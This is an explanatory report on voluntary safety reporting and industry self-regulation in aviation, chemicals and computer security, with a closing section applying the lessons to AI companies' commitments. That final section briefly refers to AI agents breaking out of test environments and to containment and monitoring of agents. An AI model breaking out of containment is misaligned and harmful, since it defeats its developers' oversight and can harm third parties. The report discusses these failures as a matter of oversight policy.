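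### How a report becomes a correction

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Dulles Airport near Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. According to NASA (2021), a United crew had misunderstood the same instruction six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The pilots told their company, but United had no system for warning other airlines.

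The FAA tried to run a reporting programme itself in 1975, with little success. It then turned to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. The FAA pays for the system but may not ask who filed a report, and NASA may not reveal the person's identity.

One case in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* concerns the holding pattern at a radio beacon called Gipper, where aircraft fly in an oval while they wait. In 2023, the pilots' chart and the controllers' chart gave different directions for the pattern, so a pilot could have turned the opposite way from what a controller expected. A report about such a problem goes through these steps:

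1. The reporter files a form online or by post.
2. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen it within five working days. An analyst may phone the reporter for details.
3. If the report describes a hazard, NASA removes anything that could identify the reporter and alerts an organisation that can fix it. For Gipper, NASA sent a notice of the kind it uses for less urgent hazards.
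4. That organisation investigates. An FAA office confirmed that the charts disagreed, told the Chicago control centre and expected to have them corrected by 5 October 2023.
5. NASA returns the part of the form that bears the reporter's name, as proof of filing, and destroys the original report.

NASA cannot order corrections. Its alert was useful because the FAA office checked the charts and had the authority to change them.

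If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who can prove they reported it within 10 days can avoid a fine or a licence suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that shows a pilot is unfit to fly. It also does not cover anyone the FAA has found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

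By April 2026, NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Monthly reports rose about 22-fold, from about 400 in the early years to 8,841 in 2023, without a matching increase in danger. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic stopped many flights. Like counts of AI incidents, these totals depend on the amount of activity and on how willing people are to report problems.

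NASA also does not verify the reports. Its *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". So the good evidence for the system is a long list of specific fixed hazards, such as the Gipper charts, rather than a measured fall in accidents.

### Reports and flight data inside airlines

Under the Aviation Safety Action Program, airline employees report possible violations to both their employer and the FAA, and neither is supposed to punish them based on the report. *Actions Needed To Strengthen FAA's Safety Oversight and Use of Partnership Programs* (Scovel 2008) describes a case that tested the limits of this protection. Scovel was then the Department of Transportation's inspector general, whose office audits the FAA.

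During maintenance, an engine sucked in and killed a mechanic, and the pilots running it reported the accident through the programme. An FAA inspector for Continental Airlines complained that a fatal accident did not belong in the programme. Scovel agreed, because the NTSB investigates fatal accidents anyway and the FAA could have learned what happened without offering anyone protection. The FAA's guidance at the time did not exclude such accidents.

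Airlines also analyse data recorded on routine flights, and the FAA runs a system that pools safety data from across the industry. If five airlines each recorded two dangerously steep approaches to the same runway in a year, each airline might blame its own crews, but someone who saw all ten would probably examine the runway's approach procedure.

Pooled data are more useful for identifying risks than for measuring them. ACSF (2026), an air charter safety group, reviewed staff reports in business aviation and found that altitude errors and close encounters with other aircraft made up about 32% of reports in each of three years. The group considered the data useful for directing attention to these risks, but not yet good enough to show how much the risks had changed.

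### The 83% fall in fatality risk

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST) brings together airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. Its members study accidents and shared data and agree on safety measures, which airlines then adopt voluntarily. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* reports that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008, which is the most impressive figure for voluntary work in aviation.

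That seems to beat the official target, but the two use different measures. In February 1997, a White House commission called for an 80% cut in the fatal accident rate within ten years (Matthews, 2007, *A Stellar CAST*). The fatal accident rate counts every fatal accident equally, while fatality risk weights each accident by the share of people on board who are killed. A crash that kills everyone counts as 1, and a crash that kills a quarter of them counts as 0.25. If crashes became easier to survive, fatality risk would fall even if the number of fatal accidents did not.

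Fatality risk also depends on very few events. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) covers 65 accidents that killed someone or destroyed an aircraft. The deaths amount to 13.9 full planeloads, or about 0.6 a year. A single crash with no survivors would exceed that average, so the choice of first and last year can change the percentage considerably.

Flying was also becoming safer almost everywhere. *Steady Improvement* (Werfelman, 2024) reports that the risk of dying on a scheduled passenger flight has fallen by about 50% in each decade for five decades. If US risk had followed that trend, it would have fallen by 50% over CAST's first decade, but it fell by 83%. On this rough comparison, the drop was 33 percentage points larger than the trend would predict. CAST might account for less than those 33 points, because new rules and technology arrived in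 the same years. Voluntary work as a whole might account for more, because NASA's reporting system had been running since 1976 and may have contributed to the earlier trend.

Terrain warning systems show how hard it is to separate the effects of voluntary programs from those of technology and regulation. The systems alert pilots who are about to fly a working aircraft into the ground. As of early 2009, no aircraft with a functioning modern version had crashed that way, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009). The FAA required the systems on US airliners during CAST's first decade, so the fall in such crashes owes a lot to engineers and to a legal requirement.

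The FAA itself rightly credits CAST for the improvement "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". CAST probably sped up the improvement by getting competitors to agree on which dangers to tackle first. Nobody can say by how much, because CAST worked across the whole industry and there was no comparable group of US airlines outside it.

### Southwest's uninspected aircraft

In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost a large part of its fuselage at 24,000 feet, and one person died. The FAA later ordered airlines to inspect older 737s for cracks every 4,500 flights. On 14 March 2007, Southwest Airlines discovered that it had missed some of these inspections. It eventually found that 46 aircraft had made about 60,000 flights in violation of the order over up to nine months.

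The next day, Southwest told its principal maintenance inspector at the FAA. He was supposed to make sure that the aircraft stayed on the ground, but instead he encouraged the airline to use the Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program, under which an airline that reports its own violation receives a letter instead of a fine. The aircraft made another 1,451 flights, carrying an estimated 145,000 passengers. When Southwest inspected the aircraft, it found cracks in five.

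On 22 March, Bobby Boutris, another FAA inspector, saw a mechanic at Chicago's Midway Airport repairing a crack in one of these aircraft. The aircraft was overdue for inspection and had been carrying passengers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA accused of looking the other way* (2008). Boutris later learned that Southwest had already told his supervisor about the problem.

The disclosure programme had sensible rules, but the FAA did not enforce them. The table follows Scovel's testimony.

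| What the programme required | What happened |
|---|---|
| The airline stops the violation immediately | Southwest stated on 19 March that it had complied, but flew affected aircraft until as late as 23 March |
| The FAA has not already learned of the violation | In 2005, the same inspector had let Southwest "disclose" a violation that an FAA inspector had found |
| The airline fixes the underlying cause | Southwest counselled its staff and planned to add one employee |
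| The airline checks that the fix worked | Southwest reported that it had, then disclosed five more violations of FAA safety orders |

The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Review of FAA's Safety Oversight of Airlines* (2008) blames an "overly collaborative relationship" between Southwest Airlines and the FAA office that oversaw it. That office's principal maintenance inspector could accept and close a disclosure without his manager's approval. His contact at Southwest, who managed both the airline's compliance with safety orders and its voluntary disclosures, had worked under him at the FAA and joined the airline two weeks after leaving the agency.

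The inspector later admitted that he should have grounded the aircraft. He told FAA investigators he had feared that doing so would have "negative consequences for the FAA". An internal review found in April 2007 that he had knowingly allowed the flights, but the FAA took no enforcement action against Southwest until November. Meanwhile, the agency suspended the oversight duties of one of the inspectors who had raised concerns for five months, because of an anonymous complaint that was never substantiated.

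Southwest's voluntary disclosure brought the missed inspections to the FAA's attention. FAA inspectors were supposed to review the airline's system for following safety orders every five years, but had not done so since 1999. Without the disclosure, the violation might have lasted longer. The programme failed at the next step, when the inspector treated the disclosure as a substitute for grounding the aircraft.

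The FAA argued that the problem was limited. Its follow-up audit of US airlines found 99% compliance with safety orders, though four carriers remained under investigation, according to Defense Daily. The inspector general was more concerned, because the FAA had the same weak controls over disclosures from other airlines.

### The penalty and the reforms

The FAA proposed fining Southwest $10.2 million in March 2008 and settled for $7.5 million a year later. Southwest would owe another $7.5 million if it failed to make 13 safety improvements, NBC DFW's *Southwest Fined for Flying Without Inspections* reports. The initial payment was only about $125 for each flight made in violation, so the publicity and the threat of a second payment probably mattered more to the airline.

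The inspector general made eight recommendations, and the FAA fully accepted six. It agreed that a second official should review each disclosure and that inspectors should confirm that the airline had fixed the cause of the problem. It rejected a proposal to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines and partly accepted one for an independent office to investigate its employees' safety concerns. In 2011, the FAA issued a rule that stops an airline from using a former FAA inspector as its representative to the agency for two years if the inspector had recently overseen that airline. AIN's *New Rule Restricts Hiring FAA Safety Inspectors* (2011) traces the rule to the Southwest case.

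These reforms did not solve the wider problem. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines' Systems for Managing Safety Risks* (2020) criticised the same FAA office again. Southwest had bought 88 used aircraft from foreign airlines, and checking that each met US standards should have taken three to four weeks. According to AirlineRatings' *Audit finds poor FAA oversight of Southwest put passengers at risk*, people authorised to act for the FAA approved 71 of them on the day Southwest submitted its own summary documents. The auditors also questioned a newer FAA policy of waiving penalties for airlines that report problems and agree to fix them, according to Claims Journal's *FAA's Oversight of Southwest Airlines Slammed by Watchdog* (2020).

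In the case covered by the second review, the FAA had accepted the airline's paperwork as proof that the aircraft were safe, whereas in 2007 it had ignored a disclosed violation.

### Boeing's delegated certification

The FAA relies on companies even more when it certifies new aircraft. Manufacturers must get the FAA's approval before they can sell an airliner, but the FAA lacks the staff to check every part of a design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of the work on its behalf.

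In March 2017, the FAA certified the first version of Boeing's 737 MAX. The aircraft included MCAS, flight-control software that could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both planes crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people in total.

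The Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee criticised Boeing in their preliminary findings for putting production pressure on its employees and making faulty assumptions about MCAS (House Transportation Committee, 2020). They also found that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA, customers and pilots, and that the Boeing employees who worked on the FAA's behalf had inherent conflicts of interest. The final report also blamed "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", according to the committee's announcement, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020).

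Delegation made it less likely that a sceptical reviewer would check the software's dangerous design, although it did not cause the crashes on its own. An employee who objects to a design may delay a product that colleagues' jobs and bonuses depend on. If that employee stays silent, the FAA may never learn of the concern.

Before the aircraft returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare readings from two sensors. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who do delegated work, penalises managers who interfere with them and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information. Congress kept delegation because the FAA would have needed far more engineers to do all the work itself.

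### The near misses over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. There had been far more warnings than before the TWA crash of 1974. FAA reporting systems had recorded thousands of close encounters between helicopters and commercial aircraft. In one, an aeroplane came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing.

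That near miss led to a working group, which recommended moving or removing helicopter Route 4. The FAA did neither, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations among the probable causes. It also cites the lack of effective data sharing between the FAA, aircraft operators and others.

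The FAA had mostly examined the encounters one at a time to see whether anyone had broken a rule. This method can miss a serious danger when everyone follows the rules but the route itself is too close to a runway. The Washington Examiner's *NTSB* reports that an NTSB investigator said managers had often discouraged staff from filing reports because the reports "made the facility look bad". The FAA closed the dangerous stretch of the route after the collision.

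### When voluntary reports are useful

A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA has usually stopped making it, so waiving the penalty does the public little harm. An airline that reports missed inspections may still be earning money by flying the uninspected aircraft. If a regulator waives the penalty without grounding the aircraft, it rewards the airline for continuing to fly them. Protection therefore works best for past mistakes, and a company that wants it for an ongoing violation should first have to stop and let somebody verify that it has.

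Who receives the report also matters. Pilots can be frank with NASA because it cannot punish them and hides their names from the regulator, which can punish them. Southwest reported to an official who could have punished it but protected it instead. Frank reporting requires some distance from the enforcer, but serious violations still have to reach someone who will act on them. NASA addresses this by excluding crimes and accidents from protection.

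A regulator must also look for violations itself, or it cannot tell whether a company that reports nothing is safe or just isn't reporting its violations. The FAA had let its own inspections at Southwest lapse for years, so it had little to compare the airline's disclosures against.

An AI company that reports its agents' break-ins is more like Southwest than like a pilot, because stopping a training run or a test is expensive. The Australian committee proposed that certain compulsory reports not be used for penalties. This would therefore be safer if a company lost that protection when it let the reported activity continue. Individual employees could use a system more like NASA's. Such a system would have let OpenAI's staff confidentially report the warning signs of May 2026 to an outside body.

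## Studies that compare members with non-members

Researchers had no non-members to compare with members of the voluntary programmes in nuclear power and aviation, but most chemical companies did not join their industry's programme, Responsible Care. Researchers have therefore compared pollution and accidents at members' and non-members' plants, with data from before and after the programme began. They have also studied similar questions about computer security, but less extensively.

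### A programme without penalties

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, after a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and the whole industry's reputation suffered. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000).

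The association required all its members to adopt the programme. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on emissions. King and Lenox point out that a company could meet the waste-reduction requirement by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. The association threatened to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but had never expelled one.

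In 1992 an outside group, the Public Interest Research Group, tested how seriously plants took the codes. It called 192 plants owned by members and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

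### Slower improvement among members

King and Lenox studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies were in Responsible Care in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants. The data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants above a certain size must report their emissions, whether or not their company is in Responsible Care.

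Chemicals differ in toxicity and big plants emit more than small ones, so a raw total of emissions would be misleading. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how small a spill triggers an emergency response under federal rules. The threshold is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size, its branch of the industry and the year, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below the prediction.

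Companies that polluted more, were larger or had better-known names were more likely to join the programme. King and Lenox measured how well known companies were by asking business students which ones they recognised. These companies had the most to gain from a better reputation for the industry, and the poor performers among them could also use the programme's reputation to hide their poor performance.

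After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. The gap was 0.045 points a year on the relative scale, about a ninth of the standard deviation in companies' yearly improvement (0.397). A gap of this size would rarely arise by chance. But when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the result was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996.

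King and Lenox also compared the years before and after the programme began, this time using total weighted emissions. From 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 10.8 percentage points, while members' rose by 1.7 (10.8 − 9.1). The gap remained significant when they allowed for permanent differences between companies. This is the study's most persuasive result, though its baseline covers only 1987 to 1989.

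Still, Responsible Care may not have made its members worse. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier. King and Lenox also suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, by drawing attention from campaigners and others to companies that had not joined. If so, non-members are a poor guide to what would have happened without the programme, and the comparison misses a benefit to the whole industry. Total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the ten years.

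### Higher pollution, after correcting for who joined

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied a longer period, 1988 to 2001, with a different method. Their sample covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to a statistically equivalent plant outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so an increase of that size would offset between three and four years of decline.

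To correct for selection, they used instrumental variables. An instrument affects whether a company joins but does not otherwise affect the outcome. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the idea with Dow Chemical. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less because it already has to do some of the work, so all of its plants are more likely to be in the programme. But the pressure in New Jersey should not directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. If the Louisiana plants of companies in this position pollute more or less than similar plants owned by other companies, membership is a plausible cause.

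The reasoning fails if Dow's engineers learn something at a plant in New Jersey and use it at one in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger assumed that such lessons did not spread significantly between plants. They ran statistical checks on this assumption, but the checks cannot prove it.

The size of the effect is also less certain than the 15.9% figure suggests. The earlier draft, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average, and it found a 7–9% increase in air pollution in only some versions of the analysis. None of these results supports the claim that the programme reduced its members' pollution, but the estimate of how much harm it did, if any, depends a good deal on the method.

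The draft also criticises the data King and Lenox used to estimate changes in plant size. Plants are supposed to give the register the ratio of this year's production to last year's, but a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might report 0.8, 8 or 80. Errors like these make a real effect harder to detect, so the lack of a significant result in one of King and Lenox's tests is only weak evidence of no effect.

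### Fewer accidents

The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies, again from 1988 to 2001. Their presentation of the work, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, shows that the answer depends strongly on the comparison. It counts 304 legally reportable accidents, each of which killed at least one person or put three in hospital.

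| Comparison | Accidents per 100 plants a year, members | Accidents per 100 plants a year, comparison | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members against non-members, uncorrected | 1.59 | 1.12 | 0.47 more |
| Members against similar non-members (matching) | Not given | Not given | 0.66 fewer |
| Members against their own estimated rate outside the programme (instrument) | 1.32 | 4.31 | 2.99 fewer |

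In the uncorrected figures, member plants were more dangerous than non-member plants. Matching each member plant with non-member plants that had a similar estimated chance of being in the programme reversed the result. Using an instrumental variable gave a far larger effect, a 69.3% reduction. The variable was the share of a company's toxic emissions that consisted of hazardous air pollutants. Strict federal rules were already forcing companies to cut these pollutants, so a company with a high share could join Responsible Care at little extra cost.

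The 69.3% figure should be treated with caution. It implies that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 a year without the programme, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. That is a very large gap to attribute to selection, even though chemical companies with riskier plants probably did join more often. The effect was also statistically significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually want, and the estimated fall in fatal accidents was not significant. Finally, the instrument is valid only if the rules on air pollutants did not directly affect accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran argue that a filter on a chimney does not stop a worker from falling, but a company that rebuilds part of a plant to meet an air rule might make it safer at the same time.

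Matching, by contrast, can adjust only for differences that the researchers measured, such as a plant's size and past inspections, and not for unmeasured ones, such as a reckless manager. The smaller estimate of 0.66 is easier to believe, and the benefit would still be worthwhile. At an average of $26 million in property damage per accident, it would prevent about $180 million in damage a year across 1,037 member plants.

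### Why accidents might fall when pollution does not

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference to what each improvement costs a company and what the company gets in return. An accident can destroy a plant, raise its insurance premiums and expose its owner to lawsuits. Many of the measures that prevent accidents are fairly cheap, such as having attentive managers who correct errors. Workers also want to avoid being hurt, so they have their own reason to follow safety instructions.

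Cutting pollution often requires new equipment or a redesigned process, which somebody has to pay for. Several of the chemicals in the federal register were not otherwise regulated, so a company that cut them might save nothing. Improving safety, however, mostly required the attention of chief executives, and Responsible Care had a good way to get it: they had to sign annual reports and meet their peers every quarter.

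This explanation fits both studies' findings, but nobody has tested it directly. The studies used different instruments and somewhat different sets of plants, so their methods could explain part of the difference in results.

The safety benefit may also have been temporary. In their 2014 draft, Li and colleagues ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. They suggest that the programme worked mainly in its early years, or that other companies caught up. The programme also had little left to add once the law required every company to do most of the same things. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013 draft) cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

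### Outside certification

King and Lenox had blamed the programme's weak results on its lack of penalties, and thought sanctions from well-informed outsiders might be needed. They contrasted it with INPO, which was backed by a regulator. In 2002 the association approved a rule requiring members to be certified by independent auditors, which took effect in 2005. Every member had to pass an audit by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

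This change applied only to members, so researchers could compare how members and non-members changed after 2005. This method is called difference-in-differences.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 plants owned by 566 companies between 1996 and 2010. They found that certification had no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in the published version of their emissions study, followed 821 plants over the same years and found no discernible effect on emissions either.

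One likely reason is that auditors checked companies' procedures rather than their emissions. Vidovic and colleagues explain in their draft that a certificate showed that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals. It did not require any particular level of emissions, so an auditor could approve a plant that polluted heavily if its managers had the right procedures.

These results don't rule out a benefit from certification. Serious accidents are so rare that, at the rate in the earlier study, the 10,315 yearly records Li and colleagues used would contain only about 130, too few to reveal a small improvement. Members also knew from 2002 that audits were coming. Any plant that prepared early would have improved before the official start date, which would make the change after 2005 look smaller.

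Andrew King has been more positive about the reform. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise". The research may well have helped bring about certification, but the later studies did not detect the fall in pollution or accidents that certification was supposed to produce.

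The industry benefited in other ways. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King) found that an accident at one chemical company did less harm to the others after the programme began. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that members had fewer planned government inspections than non-members, and possibly more lenient ones, although their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. If members were no cleaner or safer than other companies in those years, inspectors were treating them more favourably because they were members.

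### Security tools that hospitals did not really use

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2017) examined a similar gap in computer security between adopting a practice and carrying it out. The study followed thousands of US hospitals over several years and combined records of the security technology each had bought with records of data breaches. It distinguished symbolic adopters, which buy a tool mainly to look responsible, from substantive adopters, which build it into their daily work.

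Angst and colleagues found that buying more security technology was not by itself associated with fewer breaches at hospitals. For example, software that flags unusual access to patient records gives little protection if nobody has time to read the alerts. The technology was more effective at "substantive adopters", the hospitals that made it part of their everyday work, but even there the benefit took time to appear.

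The researchers used a statistical model, rather than observation of staff at work, to sort hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. They linked the groups to characteristics such as size, age and ownership. A small hospital could therefore be classed as a symbolic adopter because it resembled others with poor results, even if its real problem was a lack of money. The breach records also include only the breaches that hospitals detected and reported.

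*Too Good to Be True* (D'Arcy, Adjerid, Angst and colleagues, 2020) compares data on breaches at large companies with ratings of their social performance (their record on matters such as the environment, charity and treatment of staff). A poor record alone did not make a breach more likely. The risk was higher at companies that combined a poor record with good works peripheral to their main business, such as donations or recycling schemes. The researchers suggest that some hackers target companies they consider hypocritical.

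This result is only a correlation between a social performance rating and breaches. Managers who use charity to cover up problems might also neglect security, and that neglect could explain the breaches regardless of the hackers' motives. The study also measured social performance rather than security commitments, so it cannot show what happens when a company promises to protect its systems.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

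Cyber Essentials is closer to a voluntary security commitment. It is a UK government-backed certificate for organisations that have basic controls such as firewalls, prompt software updates and protection against malware. The basic certificate relies on a questionnaire that an assessor reviews, while a higher level includes technical tests. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* (2024) used surveys of organisations and insurance data, and found that organisations with the controls made far fewer cyber insurance claims than those without them.

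Insurance claims measure outcomes, so this is better evidence than a survey in which certified organisations say they feel safer. The controls are also sensible defences against common attacks, so it would be surprising if they had no effect. But an organisation that chooses to get a certificate has probably thought about security already. It may have better staff, newer computers and backups that let it recover from an attack without making a claim. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of the certificate.

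This example uses invented figures to show how large the error can be. Suppose 1,000 companies join a security programme and 1,000 companies of similar size do not. A researcher knows how many companies in each group had a breach in the year before the first group joined and in the year after.

| | Year before joining | Year after joining | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 60 | 40 | −20 |
| Non-members | 90 | 80 | −10 |
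| Gap between the groups | 30 | 40 | 10 |

Members had 40 breaches in the later year and non-members had 80, but members already had 30 fewer before they joined. Breaches also fell by 10 among companies that never joined, perhaps because software makers fixed some common flaws. If members would have improved by the same 10 without the programme, they would have had 50 breaches instead of 40, so the programme prevented 10, or 20% of the breaches that would otherwise have happened. Comparing only the later year's figures would suggest that it prevented 40, four times as many.

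The answer also depends on what "the same improvement" means. Breaches among non-members fell by one-ninth. If members' breaches would also have fallen by one-ninth without the programme, members would have had about 53, so the programme prevented about 13. Neither interpretation is obviously right, and a careful study would report both results.

The before-and-after comparison can still be misleading. A company might join in the same month that it hires a capable head of security, who would have reduced breaches anyway. Another might join because of an unusually bad year, and would have done better the next year by chance. For Cyber Essentials, some of the best evidence could come from organisations that needed the certificate to win a government contract. Their decision to join depended less on how careful they already were, so comparing their claims before and after would largely avoid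 the problem.

### What carries over to AI companies

The selection effects in these studies run in opposite directions. Responsible Care attracted dirtier companies, and members' plants had more accidents than other plants, while Cyber Essentials probably attracts careful organisations. AI companies that sign commitments may therefore have been either more or less secure than others to begin with. Like the early members of Responsible Care, the signatories of the White House commitments include the largest and best-known companies, which have the most to lose from a scandal in their industry.

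Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation of the chemical results also suggests which AI commitments are likely to work. A developer already wants to protect its model weights because they are its own property, so a promise to do so mostly means giving the task more attention. The developer is most likely to take cheap measures, such as removing access that staff no longer need. It has less reason to contain its agents, because much of the harm from a failure falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face. Sealed test environments and constant monitoring also cost money and slow research down. Without a penalty, a developer is therefore less likely to keep a promise of containment fully, though the damage to its reputation in 2026 has given it more reason to do so than before.

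If the outside auditors in the 2026 accord only confirm that a company has a committee and a written procedure, the chemical studies' findings on certification give little reason to expect fewer failures. Under the accord, their task is to assess whether the controls work, which is more useful. An auditor could do this by trying to get an agent out of a test environment. The hospital study is also a reason to be wary of Wang and colleagues' scores, since a company may truthfully report having a tool that its staff hardly use.

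The statistical methods are much harder to transfer. The chemical researchers had data on well over a thousand companies, while only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks. Suppose six of twelve developers sign a commitment that halves their yearly chance of a serious breach, from 20% to 10%, while the other six stay at 20%. If breaches are independent, the signatories will have fewer breached companies than the others in only about 52% of years. The two groups will have the same number in about 30% of years, and the signatories will have more in about 17%, so a very effective commitment could easily seem to have failed.

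Researchers could get more observations by counting smaller units, such as test runs or software releases, as the chemical studies did with plants. But test runs in a shared environment are not independent, so 1,000 of them provide far less information than 1,000 separate plants would.

There are also very few non-members. Almost every leading American developer has signed at least one set of commitments, and many signed on the same day. Amazon and Microsoft stayed out of the 2026 accord but had signed commitments in 2023. Responsible Care, by contrast, had about 1,370 non-members in 1990, and its membership had grown by about 30 companies by 1996.

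The most serious gap is that AI companies have no common count of breaches. Chemical plants had to report emissions and serious accidents to the government under the same rules whether or not they were members, and the emissions register began before the programme did. King and Lenox noted that the chemical industry was one of the most closely measured in the country, and that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many others. AI companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose, and California's anonymous summaries will do little to change that.

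No one can now collect a proper baseline for the 2023 commitments. If companies still have logs from that period, a confidential review could recover part of the record. For future commitments, governments could start collecting incident reports before anyone signs.
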